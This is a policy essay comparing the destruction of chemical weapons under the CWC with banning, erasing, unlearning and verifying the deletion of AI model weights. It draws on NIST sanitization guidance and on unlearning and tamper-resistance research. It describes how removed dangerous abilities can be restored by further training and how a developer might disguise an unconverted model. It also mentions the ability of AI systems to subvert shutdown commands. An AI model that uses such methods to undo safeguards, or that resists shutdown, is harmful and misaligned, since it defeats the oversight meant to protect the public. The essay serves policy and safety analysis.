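Anthropic later confirmed that a few contractors had used Mythos Preview and other models outside their assigned work. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic could contain it because the model was still on servers it controlled. If the contractors had taken the weights, they could have kept using the model after Anthropic cut off their access.

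### Publishing on purpose

Far more copies of weights exist because developers released them than because of theft or leaks. CFG says developers' reasons include a commitment to open science, the hope that outsiders will find safety problems, and a desire to increase demand for their other products. France sees Mistral's open models as a way to depend less on foreign technology.

No common standard determines which models are safe to publish, so the least cautious developer can decide for everyone. CFG cites a 2025 case in which Anthropic kept its Opus 4 model closed and warned that it might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's R1 had open weights and scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. Those benchmarks did not measure that risk, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but if it had been, Anthropic's caution would have achieved little.

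Download figures give only a rough idea of how far published models have spread, because a download of a model that fits on a laptop counts the same as a download of one that needs a data-centre machine. Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models a billion times. CFG found that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Some models in that top ten were about 400 times the size of others.

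Download counts can also be far higher or lower than the number of copies. For most models, Hugging Face counts requests for a small settings file that comes with the weights. A server that checks this file each time it restarts can add ten downloads without adding a copy. A company that downloads the weights once and copies them to 500 machines may add only one download. The counts do not measure how many people later deleted the weights.

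The developer cannot recall weights it has published. A phone manufacturer can disable an app with an update, but a weight file has no link to its developer and can run on a computer with no internet connection. Mistral could withdraw the licence for Large 4, which would make further use unlawful without preventing it. It could release a safer version, but nobody would have to install it. CFG adds that holders can remove the built-in safeguards with a little further training. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public.

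### What a ban could still do

A government could first order hosting sites to remove the model. This would stop most casual users, who look for models in one or two well-known places. It would also disrupt some existing users, because programs that run models often download the weights from the host when set up on a new machine. The order would also have to cover the compressed versions, which other companies publish under their own names.

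Removal has to be quick. At 14 minutes a copy, a single 10-gigabit link can deliver about 100 full copies of Large 4 in a day, and a large host has many such links. People who have downloaded the file can then share it over a peer-to-peer network, where participants pass pieces of it to one another and there is no central site for a government to shut down. The file remains available as long as the participants have every piece between them.

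Making possession an offence would cover people who already have the weights. It would work best against companies, universities and hospitals, which have lawyers, auditors and employees who might report them. Many would probably delete the model if the law gave them a few months, as the biological weapons treaty gave states nine months to destroy their stockpiles. The host's account records might help the authorities contact known downloaders. The offence could also let police seize a drive before anyone used the model on it to cause harm.

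A possession ban would do much less against somebody who downloaded the file anonymously, lives in another country or is already planning a serious crime. A person who receives a letter about the ban can delete one copy, say so truthfully and keep another. Possession laws also burden people who pose no threat, such as a researcher who forgot about an old drive, so the ban would also need the defences that Britain's law on abuse-image models gives innocent holders.

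Limits on commercial serving would affect the most users. The US government has already stopped a closed model this way with one order to one company. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export-control powers to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June. With an open model, the government would have to order every company that offers it to stop, but those companies are not hard to find because they advertise and take payments. Providers abroad could continue unless their own governments acted or the ban also covered remote use.

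A ban on serving a model would not reach anyone who runs it privately. For example, after AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company ran the model on its own machines, and no attacker data or stolen credentials left them. Keeping such data in-house is a good reason to want open models.

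To enforce a ban against private users, a government would have to control the computers that run the models. Renting is the easiest way to get one. The 4-bit version of Large 4 just fits in the memory of eight H100 chips. These would cost about $250,000 to buy at the 2025 price, but if each rented for $3 an hour, all eight would cost $24 an hour. A law could require cloud companies to check who their customers are and log the models they load. Users who wanted to avoid these checks would have to buy the chips or run the model more slowly on a desktop computer. Such a law would probably stop many small criminal groups from running the model at scale, but not a state or a wealthy company.

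Scher and Thiergart describe two ways governments could then track the chips people buy. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. New chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Like the model tenancy ledger, this method would fail if somebody extracted the secret key inside the chip.

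Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is running, and some controls on training would not stop people from running a published model. For example, Scher and Thiergart consider limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of 128 chips. This would make training across many groups impractical, because the groups would have to exchange enormous amounts of data, but each group could still produce text efficiently. That is an advantage for an agreement to prevent new models, but inspectors enforcing a ban on a model that anyone can download would also have to check what the chips are doing.

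### Who keeps a trillion-parameter file

The strongest argument against banning model weights is that a ban can't reach models that have already been released. A commentary in AI Frontiers makes a version of this argument, saying that companies profit from spreading their models widely and that chipmaking is only temporarily concentrated in a few firms. If Chinese manufacturers eventually produce comparable chips, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to decide who gets them. The commentary also suggests that if open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, governments will have less reason to stockpile the most advanced chips, so there would be fewer large purchases to monitor.

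One reply is that few people keep a trillion-parameter file and fewer can run it. The claim about running it is more convincing, because storing a file the size of Large 4 costs little. Many people probably delete their copies when they need the space or a better model appears, but those who expect a ban have a reason to keep them.

Nobody knows how many full copies of Large 4, or of any other published model that size, still exist. Downloads don't have to be registered, and a survey taken after a ban would depend on holders admitting to a crime. Suppose 2,000 people downloaded the complete file, 95 per cent of them later deleted it, and 90 per cent of the rest deleted it because of a ban. Ten copies would remain. That would be a great success if the aim was to reduce use, but any of the ten holders could put the model back online.

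Running the model is harder, and a ban could make a difference there. It could remove the model from ordinary business software, deny it to most people who would misuse it on impulse, and make it expensive to run thousands of copies at once. Those limits would be worthwhile for a model whose main danger is large-scale fraud or automated hacking. As with a hidden copy, a ban would do little against a state, or against harm that requires only one copy running slowly.

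A government that wants to eliminate a model, rather than make it rarer, therefore has to act before its developer publishes it. Mistral left 23 days between previewing Large 4 and releasing its weights. A regulator with enough staff and the legal power to delay publication could have tested the model in that time. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had ranked Mistral last of nine companies on safety that summer and urged it to publish a full safety framework. CFG proposes that developers release weights only when credible evidence shows that the risks are manageable, with stricter requirements for more capable models. If such a rule delays a harmless model, the developer can publish it later.

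## Destroying chemical agents and erasing weights

After inspectors confirm a declaration, the holder must destroy the items it declared. The CWC defines destroying a chemical as converting it "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons. Destroying a shell or rocket means making it permanently unusable. These rules appear in *Destruction of Chemical Weapons and Its Verification Pursuant to Article IV*, a part of the treaty's verification annex reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

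Each state chooses how to destroy its chemical weapons, but it may not dump them in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. Dumping and burial can leave the agent intact for years, so somebody could recover it, and all three methods can poison the surroundings. States must destroy the weapons at plants designed for that purpose.

Most plants use incineration or neutralisation, both of which break down the agent's original molecules. An incinerator burns the agent at high temperature in a closed furnace, then cleans the gases before releasing them. In neutralisation, operators mix the agent with water and a chemical that reacts with it, producing a much less toxic liquid that needs further treatment.

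The treaty also required states to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous weapons within three years of the treaty coming into force, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and the rest within ten, by April 2007. Members could extend the last deadline to April 2012 at the latest, but the United States missed that date by more than 11 years.

### The American stockpile

The US Army used to get rid of outdated chemical weapons by secretly loading them onto old ships and sinking them. After 5,600 sheep died next to an Army test site in Utah in 1968, Congress pressured the Army into admitting that it was storing chemical weapons in eight states. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *U.S. is destroying the last of its once-vast chemical weapons arsenal* (2023), public anger then stopped the Army from sinking the rest, so it turned to incinerators.

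In 1985, Congress ordered the Defense Department to destroy the stockpile by September 1994. The Army expected to spend about $1.7 billion, according to GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Three years later, Congress moved the deadline to April 1997, and the estimate rose to $3.1 billion. In *Chemical Weapons* (1990), GAO concluded that the Army would miss that deadline too. The Army blamed stricter environmental rules, budget cuts and delays at its plants.

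By 1993, the planned cost of destroying the US stockpile was nearly $8 billion. GAO's *Chemical Weapons Destruction* (1993) found that unreliable equipment was slowing the incineration plant on Johnston Island in the Pacific. The estimate rose to $15 billion in 1998 and $24 billion in 2001, according to GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2003), and The Salt Lake Tribune puts the final cost at close to $42 billion. Inflation explains little of the increase, because the 1985 estimate of $1.7 billion equals a little under $5 billion in 2023 dollars.

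By January 2012, the Army had destroyed about 90 per cent of the stockpile, at seven sites. The rest was at two depots, one in Colorado and one in Kentucky. The figures for these two depots come from *Program Executive Office, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Overview* (2026) by PEO ACWA, the office responsible for destroying the last 10 per cent, and the daily averages are calculated from those figures.

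| | Colorado | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2,613 US tons of mustard | 523 US tons of mustard and nerve agent |
| Munitions | 780,078 | 101,764 |
| Main method chosen | 2002 | 2003 |
| Destruction began | March 2015 | June 2019 |
| Destruction ended | 22 June 2023 | 7 July 2023 |
| Average per day | 258 munitions | 68 munitions |

At a Pentagon briefing after the last rocket was destroyed, an official said the country had destroyed over 30,000 metric tons of agent since 1997. He probably meant US tons, which are about a tenth lighter. The last two sites held 3,136 US tons. If that was 10 per cent of the stockpile, the total was about 31,000 US tons, or 28,000 metric tons.

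The weapons caused part of the delay. They were not designed to be taken apart, and most contained explosives next to the poison. In Kentucky, workers X-rayed the tubes containing the rockets for leaks before robots took over. In Colorado, robots pierced, drained and washed each shell, then baked the empty body at about 815°C. Some of the mustard agent had solidified and would not drain, so the plants heated those munitions whole in sealed chambers.

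Opposition from people living nearby caused much of the rest. Craig Williams, a cabinetmaker, lived five miles from the Kentucky depot when the Army announced in 1984 that it would burn nerve agent there. He and others asked what would come out of the chimney, and organised when they got no answers. Activists eventually blocked incinerators in four states, and in 1996 Congress set up a programme to test alternatives.

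Michael Abaie, the official who ran the programme, said in the Department of Defense's *Senior Officials Host Media Roundtable on the Successful Destruction* that his staff had to develop new technologies, then design, build and test plants that used them. He called permits probably one of the biggest challenges. The second stage of treatment planned for Kentucky turned out to be less safe than intended, so the plant sent its neutralised liquid to a facility in Texas, which incinerated it.

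At both sites, preparation took longer than destruction. Colorado spent 13 years preparing and eight destroying munitions, while Kentucky spent 16 preparing and four destroying. Abaie put the cost of the last 10 per cent of the stockpile at a little over $13.5 billion, which is about $15,000 per munition or $4.3 million per ton. If the $42 billion total includes that sum, the first 90 per cent cost about $1 million per ton.

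The plants then had to be cleaned and closed, which Abaie expected to cost another $2 billion to $3 billion. In September 2025, the Kentucky plant was still destroying drained rocket warheads because traces of agent remained on them. PEO ACWA expects closure to finish in the 2028 fiscal year.

The Army could already get rid of chemical weapons cheaply by sinking them at sea. Much of the $42 billion went on destroying them completely without poisoning workers or neighbours. Erasing a file poses no such danger, so a developer can use the fastest method that works.

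### Overwriting, purging and shredding

The US standards agency, NIST, publishes guidance on erasing data so that nobody can recover it with a given amount of effort. The details here come from the July draft of the latest revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which describes three levels of erasure: clear, purge and destroy. According to NIST's September announcement of the final version, also titled *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (NIST, 2025), the revision leaves most technical detail to other standards but expands the advice on destroying encryption keys.

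Ordinary deletion usually removes only the file's entry in an index, so it does not reach even the first level. A program clears a drive by overwriting it with zeros or other meaningless data. On a magnetic hard disk, this typically hinders recovery even by an advanced laboratory. Some organisations used to overwrite a disk up to 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because the extra passes add very little protection.

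Solid-state drives are harder to overwrite. They store data in flash memory cells, which wear out, so they spread writes among the cells and keep some spare. When a computer writes over a file, the drive may put the new data in fresh cells and leave the old data where it was. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of cells, where the user can access only 900. The other 124 gigabytes may contain old data that an overwriting program cannot reach.

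That is about a fifth of the 605-gigabyte version of Mistral Large 4, and a fifth of a model will not run. But a developer with many drives might have a different fifth left on each. If the surviving pieces are random, then after overwriting *n* drives:

chance that a given piece survives on none of them = 0.8^*n*

For 100 drives, this is about 1 in 5 billion. Even if the file is split into 605,000 one-megabyte pieces, the drives together would almost certainly still contain every piece. This is a worst case because it assumes that the spare cells contain only pieces of the model. Reading those cells would also take specialist equipment. Still, it is a good reason not to rely on overwriting for a fleet of solid-state drives.

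Purging a drive usually means using its built-in erase commands, which can also reach the spare cells. If the commands work properly, even an advanced laboratory can't recover the data, and the owner can reuse the drive. But the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them correctly. The commands also normally erase the whole drive, which is a problem if it contains other people's files. Degaussing, an older method, erases magnetic disks with a strong magnetic field. It can break a solid-state drive without erasing the data, so a drive that no longer works may still contain the model.

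The last level is to destroy the drive by burning, melting, shredding or grinding it. Bending it or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read. Even shredding has become less reliable as drives have become denser, and Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend it only for the least sensitive data. For example, if a memory chip stores 128 gigabytes on 100 square millimetres, a fragment two millimetres on each side could contain about 5 gigabytes. Melting the chip avoids this problem.

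### Copies on other machines

All three methods work on one drive at a time, but other copies of the weights may be on machines the developer can't reach or easily find. A cloud company normally stores several replicas of a customer's file on different drives, sometimes in different cities, and may keep older versions too. The customer can ask for deletion but can't shred the drives, which also contain other customers' data.

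A command sent over a network cannot erase offline backups. If a backup tape is in a warehouse, somebody has to fetch it. Until then, anyone restoring an old server from that tape could accidentally restore the model too.

Copies in working memory disappear when the machine loses power, but they are easy to overlook. A server that loaded the model before its drive was wiped can keep running it and can write the weights to a new drive. Some systems also save the contents of memory to disk when a program crashes, which can create an unintended copy of the weights.

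The order of the work therefore matters. If the developer in the earlier example, with 9,208 copies, starts by wiping the drives in its 4,500 serving machines, its management software may treat the missing files as a fault and reload them from central storage. The developer should first turn off automatic copying and backups, then shut down the machines running the model, and then erase the stored files. It also has to get its contractors and cloud hosts to do the same.

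### Destroying the key

Cryptographic erasure avoids much of this work. The developer encrypts the weights before storing them and later destroys the key to eliminate them. The encrypted file remains, but nobody can read it. Destroying the key can take a fraction of a second, according to Chandramouli and Hibbard, and cryptographic erasure may be the only workable method for cloud storage.

The developer could encrypt each stored copy of the weights with its own key, then encrypt all of those keys with a single master key. Destroying the master key would make every copy unreadable at once, including tapes in the warehouse and replicas at the cloud company. A stolen copy would also become unreadable if the thief had taken the encrypted file without the key.

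Guessing the key is infeasible because a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. A billion computers each trying a billion keys a second would need around 10^51 years to try them all. The protection is only as strong as the weaker of the encryption method and the key, so the main risk is a flaw in the method. Someone who kept the encrypted file could wait for researchers to find one.

Destroying the key is enough only if two conditions hold. The first is that no unencrypted copy ever left the protected system. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on this method if somebody turned on encryption after storing the sensitive data, or if nobody knows whether they did. For a model, that means encrypting every checkpoint from the start of training. Running the model also creates unencrypted copies, because most machines decrypt the weights as they load them. In the illustration, 4,500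 readable copies would remain in memory until the developer switched the machines off.

The other condition is that no second key exists. This can be hard to establish because careful companies keep spare keys in case they lose one. Encryption software may also leave keys elsewhere on the drive. A 256-bit key is only 64 characters in hexadecimal, the usual notation, so an engineer could copy it onto paper. The paper would be much easier to hide than a terabyte of data, though it would be useful only to someone who could also get the encrypted file.

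When software handles the encryption, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend combining cryptographic erasure with another method, unless the organisation is confident that it has protected its keys and destroyed every copy of them. A ban could require the same combination. The developer would first destroy the key, which would disable most copies of the weights immediately, and then erase or destroy the drives it can reach. A law that copied the CWC's definition of destruction should probably not accept destroying the key alone, because anyone with a spare key could reverse it.

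### Minutes instead of decades

The overwriting times below assume that a fast solid-state drive writes two gigabytes a second and a hard disk writes 250 megabytes a second. The illustration has 4,708 copies outside working memory, and for simplicity each counts as one terabyte.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Overwrite one copy on a solid-state drive | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| Overwrite one copy on a hard disk | 67 minutes |
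| Overwrite 4,708 copies on solid-state drives, one after another | 27 days |
| Overwrite 4,708 copies, each on its own solid-state drive, at the same time | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| Destroy a key | A fraction of a second |
| Destroy the last 881,842 American chemical munitions | A little over 8 years |

Physically destroying the drives would not cost much more than erasing them. If the developer melted the drives from all 4,500 serving machines and replaced them at $2,000 per machine, it would spend $9 million. The United States spent 1,500 times as much destroying the chemical weapons at its last two depots. The developer's main loss would be the model itself, which might have earned billions of dollars.

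Erasing weights is therefore trivial compared with destroying chemical agents, but it is hard to know that no copy remains. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation already knows where its sensitive information is, and they call the job of finding out "outside of the scope" of their guidance. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital throwing out old computers, but a government enforcing a ban would have to find the copies before it could have them erased.

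The CWC staged its deadlines partly so that no state had to disarm much faster than the others. Rival governments could not get the same reassurance by erasing a percentage of their copies each year, because any remaining copy would still be the whole model. They could instead agree to erase whole models one at a time, perhaps starting with the least capable, so that each government would have less to lose if its rival had kept a copy.

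## Removing a dangerous ability and keeping the model

Erasing a model also erases its useful abilities. If a developer could remove only the dangerous ability, it would lose less money and have less reason to hide a copy. The chemical and biological weapons treaties both let states keep part of what they would otherwise have to destroy, but on very different terms.

### What the treaties let states keep

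The BWC lets states divert equipment and means of delivery, as well as stocks, to peaceful purposes, according to the treaty text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*. A laboratory could keep a fermenter and use it to make vaccines. It could also keep some of the bacteria for research, and they would be as dangerous as before. No outside body had to check compliance. In the United States, the heads of federal departments certified their own compliance to the president in January 1976.

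The CWC is stricter. States had to destroy the weapons, apart from small withdrawals for permitted uses. OPCW (2025) reports that states withdrew 2.913 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals, out of more than 70,000 tonnes of Category 1 weapons. States also had to destroy the factories, but Article V of the treaty, as published by OPCW, lets them ask to convert one "in exceptional cases of compelling need". By the end of 2023, 14 states had declared 97 plants, destroyed 74 and converted the other 23.

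The verification annex, also published by OPCW, sets the conditions. The state must explain why it needs the plant, what it will make there and how it will avoid keeping a weapons capability on standby. Inspectors visit before the treaty's members decide whether to allow this. The state must destroy all specialised equipment and remove any features an ordinary chemical works would not have. For ten years afterwards, inspectors can enter at any time, look at everything and take samples. OPCW's Executive Council then decides which checks should continue.

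Article V also requires that the converted plant be no easier to turn into a weapons plant than any other factory used for peaceful purposes.

Libya converted part of its Rabta plant, where it had made mustard agent in the 1980s while claiming to make medicine. The treaty's deadline for conversions had passed before Libya joined, so the members had to change the rule. OPCW's *Request by the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) records their approval of the plan, which gave Libya three years from the rule change. The plant was to make vaccines and medicines for diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis (OPCW, 2005). OPCW hoped that the option to convert plants would encourage the remaining 27 states to join. Libyan Express' *Libya reinstated to Chemical Weapons Watchdog* reports that inspectors were still visiting Rabta in November 2024.

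### How unlearning works

Inspectors at a weapons plant can list the specialised equipment and watch workers cut it up. A model normally has no separate part for dangerous knowledge, because training on every subject adjusts the same weights. Developers instead try to remove the ability by altering the weights, a method called unlearning.

The developer starts with two collections of text. The forget set covers the dangerous subject, and the retain set covers what the model should still be able to do. In the simplest method, a program runs passages from the forget set through the model and reverses the usual training rule:

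new weight = old weight + step size × slope of the error on the forget set

The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting those passages. Alone, this would soon make the model worse at everything else too, so the program also trains the model normally on the retain set. The developer stops when the model fails questions on the dangerous subject but still does well on other subjects.

Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model to shift its intermediate results for dangerous text away from their old values while keeping those for ordinary text the same.

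Researchers need questions that test for dangerous knowledge without teaching it to measure whether unlearning works. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published a set of such questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and many later studies use it. The set has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, RMU, which lowered a model's score on these questions while preserving its general ability.

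A low score can mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it no longer produces it when asked in the usual way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites a series of studies in which unlearned models still produced the forgotten material when researchers prompted them differently.

### Models that never saw the material

A developer can avoid this problem by removing the dangerous text before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For another, a program removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8 per cent of the total. A milder version of the filter used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and put the harmless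 ones back.

The filtered models did no better than chance on dangerous biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and they showed no loss on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them for about 10,000 more steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models still resisted learning the subject. Developers' existing safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps. Even further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, so a customer could undo it by accident.

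The filtered models still did well when a question came with a summary of a paper containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no safeguard held when the researchers combined supplied text with further training. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. But an expert would probably get more out of the document than a novice, and a model that already knows the subject may get more out of it than a filtered one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that nobody appears to have tested this directly in large models.

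Filtering cannot convert an existing model, which is the bigger limitation for a ban. The developer has to train a replacement, which for Mistral Large 4 would mean paying for another run on thousands of chips. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests a middle route, training a student model on the outputs of an unlearned one so that the student never receives the weights in which the old ability may survive. But in these experiments the student went through as many training steps as the original had, so the saving may be small.

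*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method closer to converting a factory. During training, it steers dangerous knowledge into a chosen group of weights, which the developer can later delete. This removed the knowledge more thoroughly than filtering, with less damage to related subjects, but it took more computing. Even weak filtering set the model back on other subjects by the equivalent of 7 per cent of its training, a loss that the general tests in *Deep Ignorance* may have been too coarse to detect. A developer would have to choose this method before training, so it could help with future models but not with those that exist when a ban begins.

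### How easily the ability returns

Results from 2026 are discouraging for unlearning. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences largely failed. Models treated with older unlearning methods rapidly recovered the forgotten material. A newer method, described in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), slowed this recovery but still did worse than training a new model without the material.

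In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) also cast doubt on filtering. They prove that even if a model lacks certain information, that alone cannot guarantee it will be slow to learn it. Two sets of weights can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds, so any guarantee based only on the information a model contains has to account for the weights that learn fastest.

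They then tested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models by giving each the same short course of further training on dangerous biology. They repeated the test with versions whose weights they had changed without changing the models' answers. The scores below are averages of three runs on questions left out of that training.

| Model | Score after further training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 45.3% |
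| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 42.7% |

The change cut the filtered model's disadvantage from about 15 points to 6. The filtered model caught up completely on the questions used in training. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance, but this goes further than their results support. They ran only 293 training steps, the scores varied by several points between runs, and the filtered model still scored lower on new questions. Better guessing may also explain part of the gains. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the benchmark's biology questions.

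The last row of the table is more worrying for a regulator. The unfiltered model had been trained on all the dangerous material, yet after this change it appeared at least as resistant as the filtered one. A dishonest developer might be able to pass off an unconverted model as a converted one by making the same change.

### What a converted model would have to show

A regulator could adapt the CWC's standard for converted factories. A model that had a dangerous ability removed would have to be no easier to return to its dangerous state than a comparable model that never had the ability. The regulator would need a comparison model, probably one trained on filtered data, and would have testers try equally hard to give both models the ability.

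A regulator could measure the effect of filtering in terms of training effort. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calculates how much computing an ordinary model would need to match a filtered one on the unwanted subject. If a filtered model trained with 10^22 operations does only as well as an ordinary model trained with 10^20, filtering has made training on that subject a hundred times less effective. This measures the filtered model's ability before any further training, so the regulator would also need to measure how quickly the model could catch up.

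| Test | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| Ask about the dangerous subject in many different ways | The model still has the ability |
| Ask again with relevant documents supplied | Someone else can supply the missing knowledge |
| Train the model on harmless material, then ask again | An ordinary customer could restore the ability by accident |
| Try to restore the ability in both the converted model and the comparison model | If the converted model recovers faster, the ability was only suppressed |

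Tests can only put an upper limit on the time needed to restore a removed ability. If testers restore it in a day, it takes a day at most, but if they give up after a month, somebody with a better method might still do it in an hour. Rosati and colleagues define a certificate as a minimum recovery time that holds against every attack in a stated class, and no number of failed attempts can prove one.

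The developer should not be the only tester, because it has little reason to try hard. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, some of whose researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*, could run the tests. That study's longest attempts each took about 17 hours on two chips, so a regulator could run many attempts on a small model, though a model the size of Large 4 would need far more hardware. Testers who restored the ability would have made a banned model, so they would need to work on isolated machines and erase it afterward. They should also keep some tests secret. *TamperBench* is public, which makes results comparable but also lets developers prepare for it.

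The regulator would have to repeat the tests after any change to the model. It would also have to repeat them whenever a better way of restoring abilities appears, even if a matching hash shows that the files are unchanged. *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, and Rosati and colleagues published their challenge in October 2026. The model files did not change in that time, but anyone who had certified them in 2025 would have needed to reconsider. The certification of a converted factory is less likely to become outdated in this way, because converting the factory back requires new equipment that inspectors can see.

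Restoring an ability may leave much less evidence for inspectors to find. The 10,000-step attempts in *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 10^19 arithmetic operations, about 1/800 of the lower limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. If a converted model regained its ability after that much training, chip inspectors would probably not notice.

Repeated testing is useful only if somebody can act on a failure. A company that runs the model on its own servers can monitor what users ask for and withdraw the model if it fails a test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends several layers of protection of this kind because none is sufficient alone. A developer that has published the converted weights can't take them back, so a regulator should demand much stronger evidence before allowing publication, which would be hard to justify on present results.

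Some abilities may also be impossible to remove separately. The American bill's new department would supervise the removal of abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands", as Sanders and Casar put it. A developer can collect documents about dangerous viruses, but no obvious set of documents teaches a model to subvert shutdown commands. Skill at cyberattack overlaps with ordinary programming, so removing it could ruin much of what customers pay for.

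### The original weights

Unlearning produces a new file and leaves the old one intact. After making a safe model, the developer in the earlier illustration would still have 9,208 copies of the dangerous one. It would have to erase them all, including backups and late checkpoints, for the conversion to achieve anything.

Some unlearning methods make it easier to overlook a surviving copy of the original model. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, applied circuit breaking through adapters. If the developer stores the adapter separately from the original weights, anyone with the supposedly converted model can restore the dangerous ability by running it without the adapter. A regulator should require the developer to merge the adapter into the weights permanently, then destroy the separate copies of both.

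The developer will want to keep the original until the converted version passes its tests. A regulator could allow this for a few months if the developer encrypted the original and gave the key to a custodian, who would destroy the key once the tests were over.

Researchers might ask for a longer exception. *ABC-Bench* (2026) supports proposals to leave the most hazardous biological abilities out of widely available models while letting accredited researchers use them. The CWC similarly lets a state make Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes at a single small-scale facility, which is too small to supply an army. But a research laboratory with one copy of the original weights would have the complete banned model, so it would need the same security and inspections that the developer had before the conversion.

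## Proving that a declared item was destroyed

A holder that destroys a banned item must also convince other governments that it did. Iraq destroyed its hidden weapons in 1991 with no inspectors present, and inspectors could not confirm the destruction over the next twelve years. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by requiring states to destroy their weapons in front of inspectors.

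### Watching a shell

OPCW inspectors can enter any part of a destruction plant or the storage site throughout their stay, and they keep a running inventory of the weapons still to be destroyed. They also watch closed-circuit video and the screens that track the destruction process, and they read the plant's records. Part of their job is to catch diversion, such as staff piping agent into a hidden tank.

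The figures from each stage have to agree. Suppose a depot sends the plant 1,000 shells, each filled with 3 kilograms of sarin. The plant should drain 3,000 kilograms. If only 2,940 kilograms reach the tank, inspectors have to account for the other 60, which may be residue inside the shells. They can check this by weighing some shells before and after cleaning.

Within 30 days of finishing, the state certifies that it has destroyed all the chemical weapons it declared, and the OPCW confirms the quantity.

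Inspectors can verify destruction by watching it because a shell can be in only one place. Once they have seen a shell go through the furnace, they know the army doesn't have the same shell in another depot. The certificate covers only declared weapons because the army may still have shells it never declared. Even so, destroying the shell leaves the army with 3 kilograms less sarin.

### Watching a file

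If an inspector watches an engineer delete Mistral Large 4 from a server, that is weak evidence that even that copy is gone. The inspector sees only what the developer's computer displays, and ordinary deletion leaves the data on the drive.

The inspector could instead compute the file's hash with trusted software, remove the drive and watch somebody melt it. The inspector would then know as much about that drive as a chemical inspector knows about a burned shell.

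However, melting the drive does not show whether somebody copied the file first. For example, one developer may never have copied its model, while another with an identical server copied its model to a portable drive last year, buried that drive and removed the entry from the server's log. Copying did not change the original file, so the two servers now contain the same data, and any test an inspector runs on them will give the same result for both.

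Better cryptography can't solve this, because the argument applies to every possible test of the server. To tell the developers apart, the inspector needs evidence from somewhere else, such as a witness, a log kept by another company, or the buried drive. The same problem arises with encrypted files. Someone who claims to have deleted one may have kept a copy, which can be decrypted just like the original if the key becomes available (Broadbent and Islam, 2019, *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*).

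### Filling the memory

A developer may want to keep using its servers after erasing a model, and inspectors may not trust the servers' own erase commands. A proof of secure erasure is a way to check that a device has overwritten its memory. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced the idea in 2010 for cheap networked devices that might contain malicious software.

In the simplest version, the inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks for all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so the device can return everything only if it has stored everything, which leaves no room for its old contents. If it kept 32 bytes of old data, it would have to guess 256 random bits, with a 1 in 2^256 chance of getting them all right.

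Perito and Tsudik's protocol makes the reply much shorter. The device sends back a short code computed from the random data, using the last bits it receives as a key (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025, *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*). It can't start the calculation until those bits arrive, so it has to store the rest in the meantime. The inspector computes the same code and compares the two.

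Filling a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) at 10 gigabytes a second takes:

10^15 bytes ÷ 10^10 bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

The short code avoids the need to send all the data back, which would take another 28 hours at the same speed. Inspectors could also shorten the test by filling many machines at once, each over its own connection.

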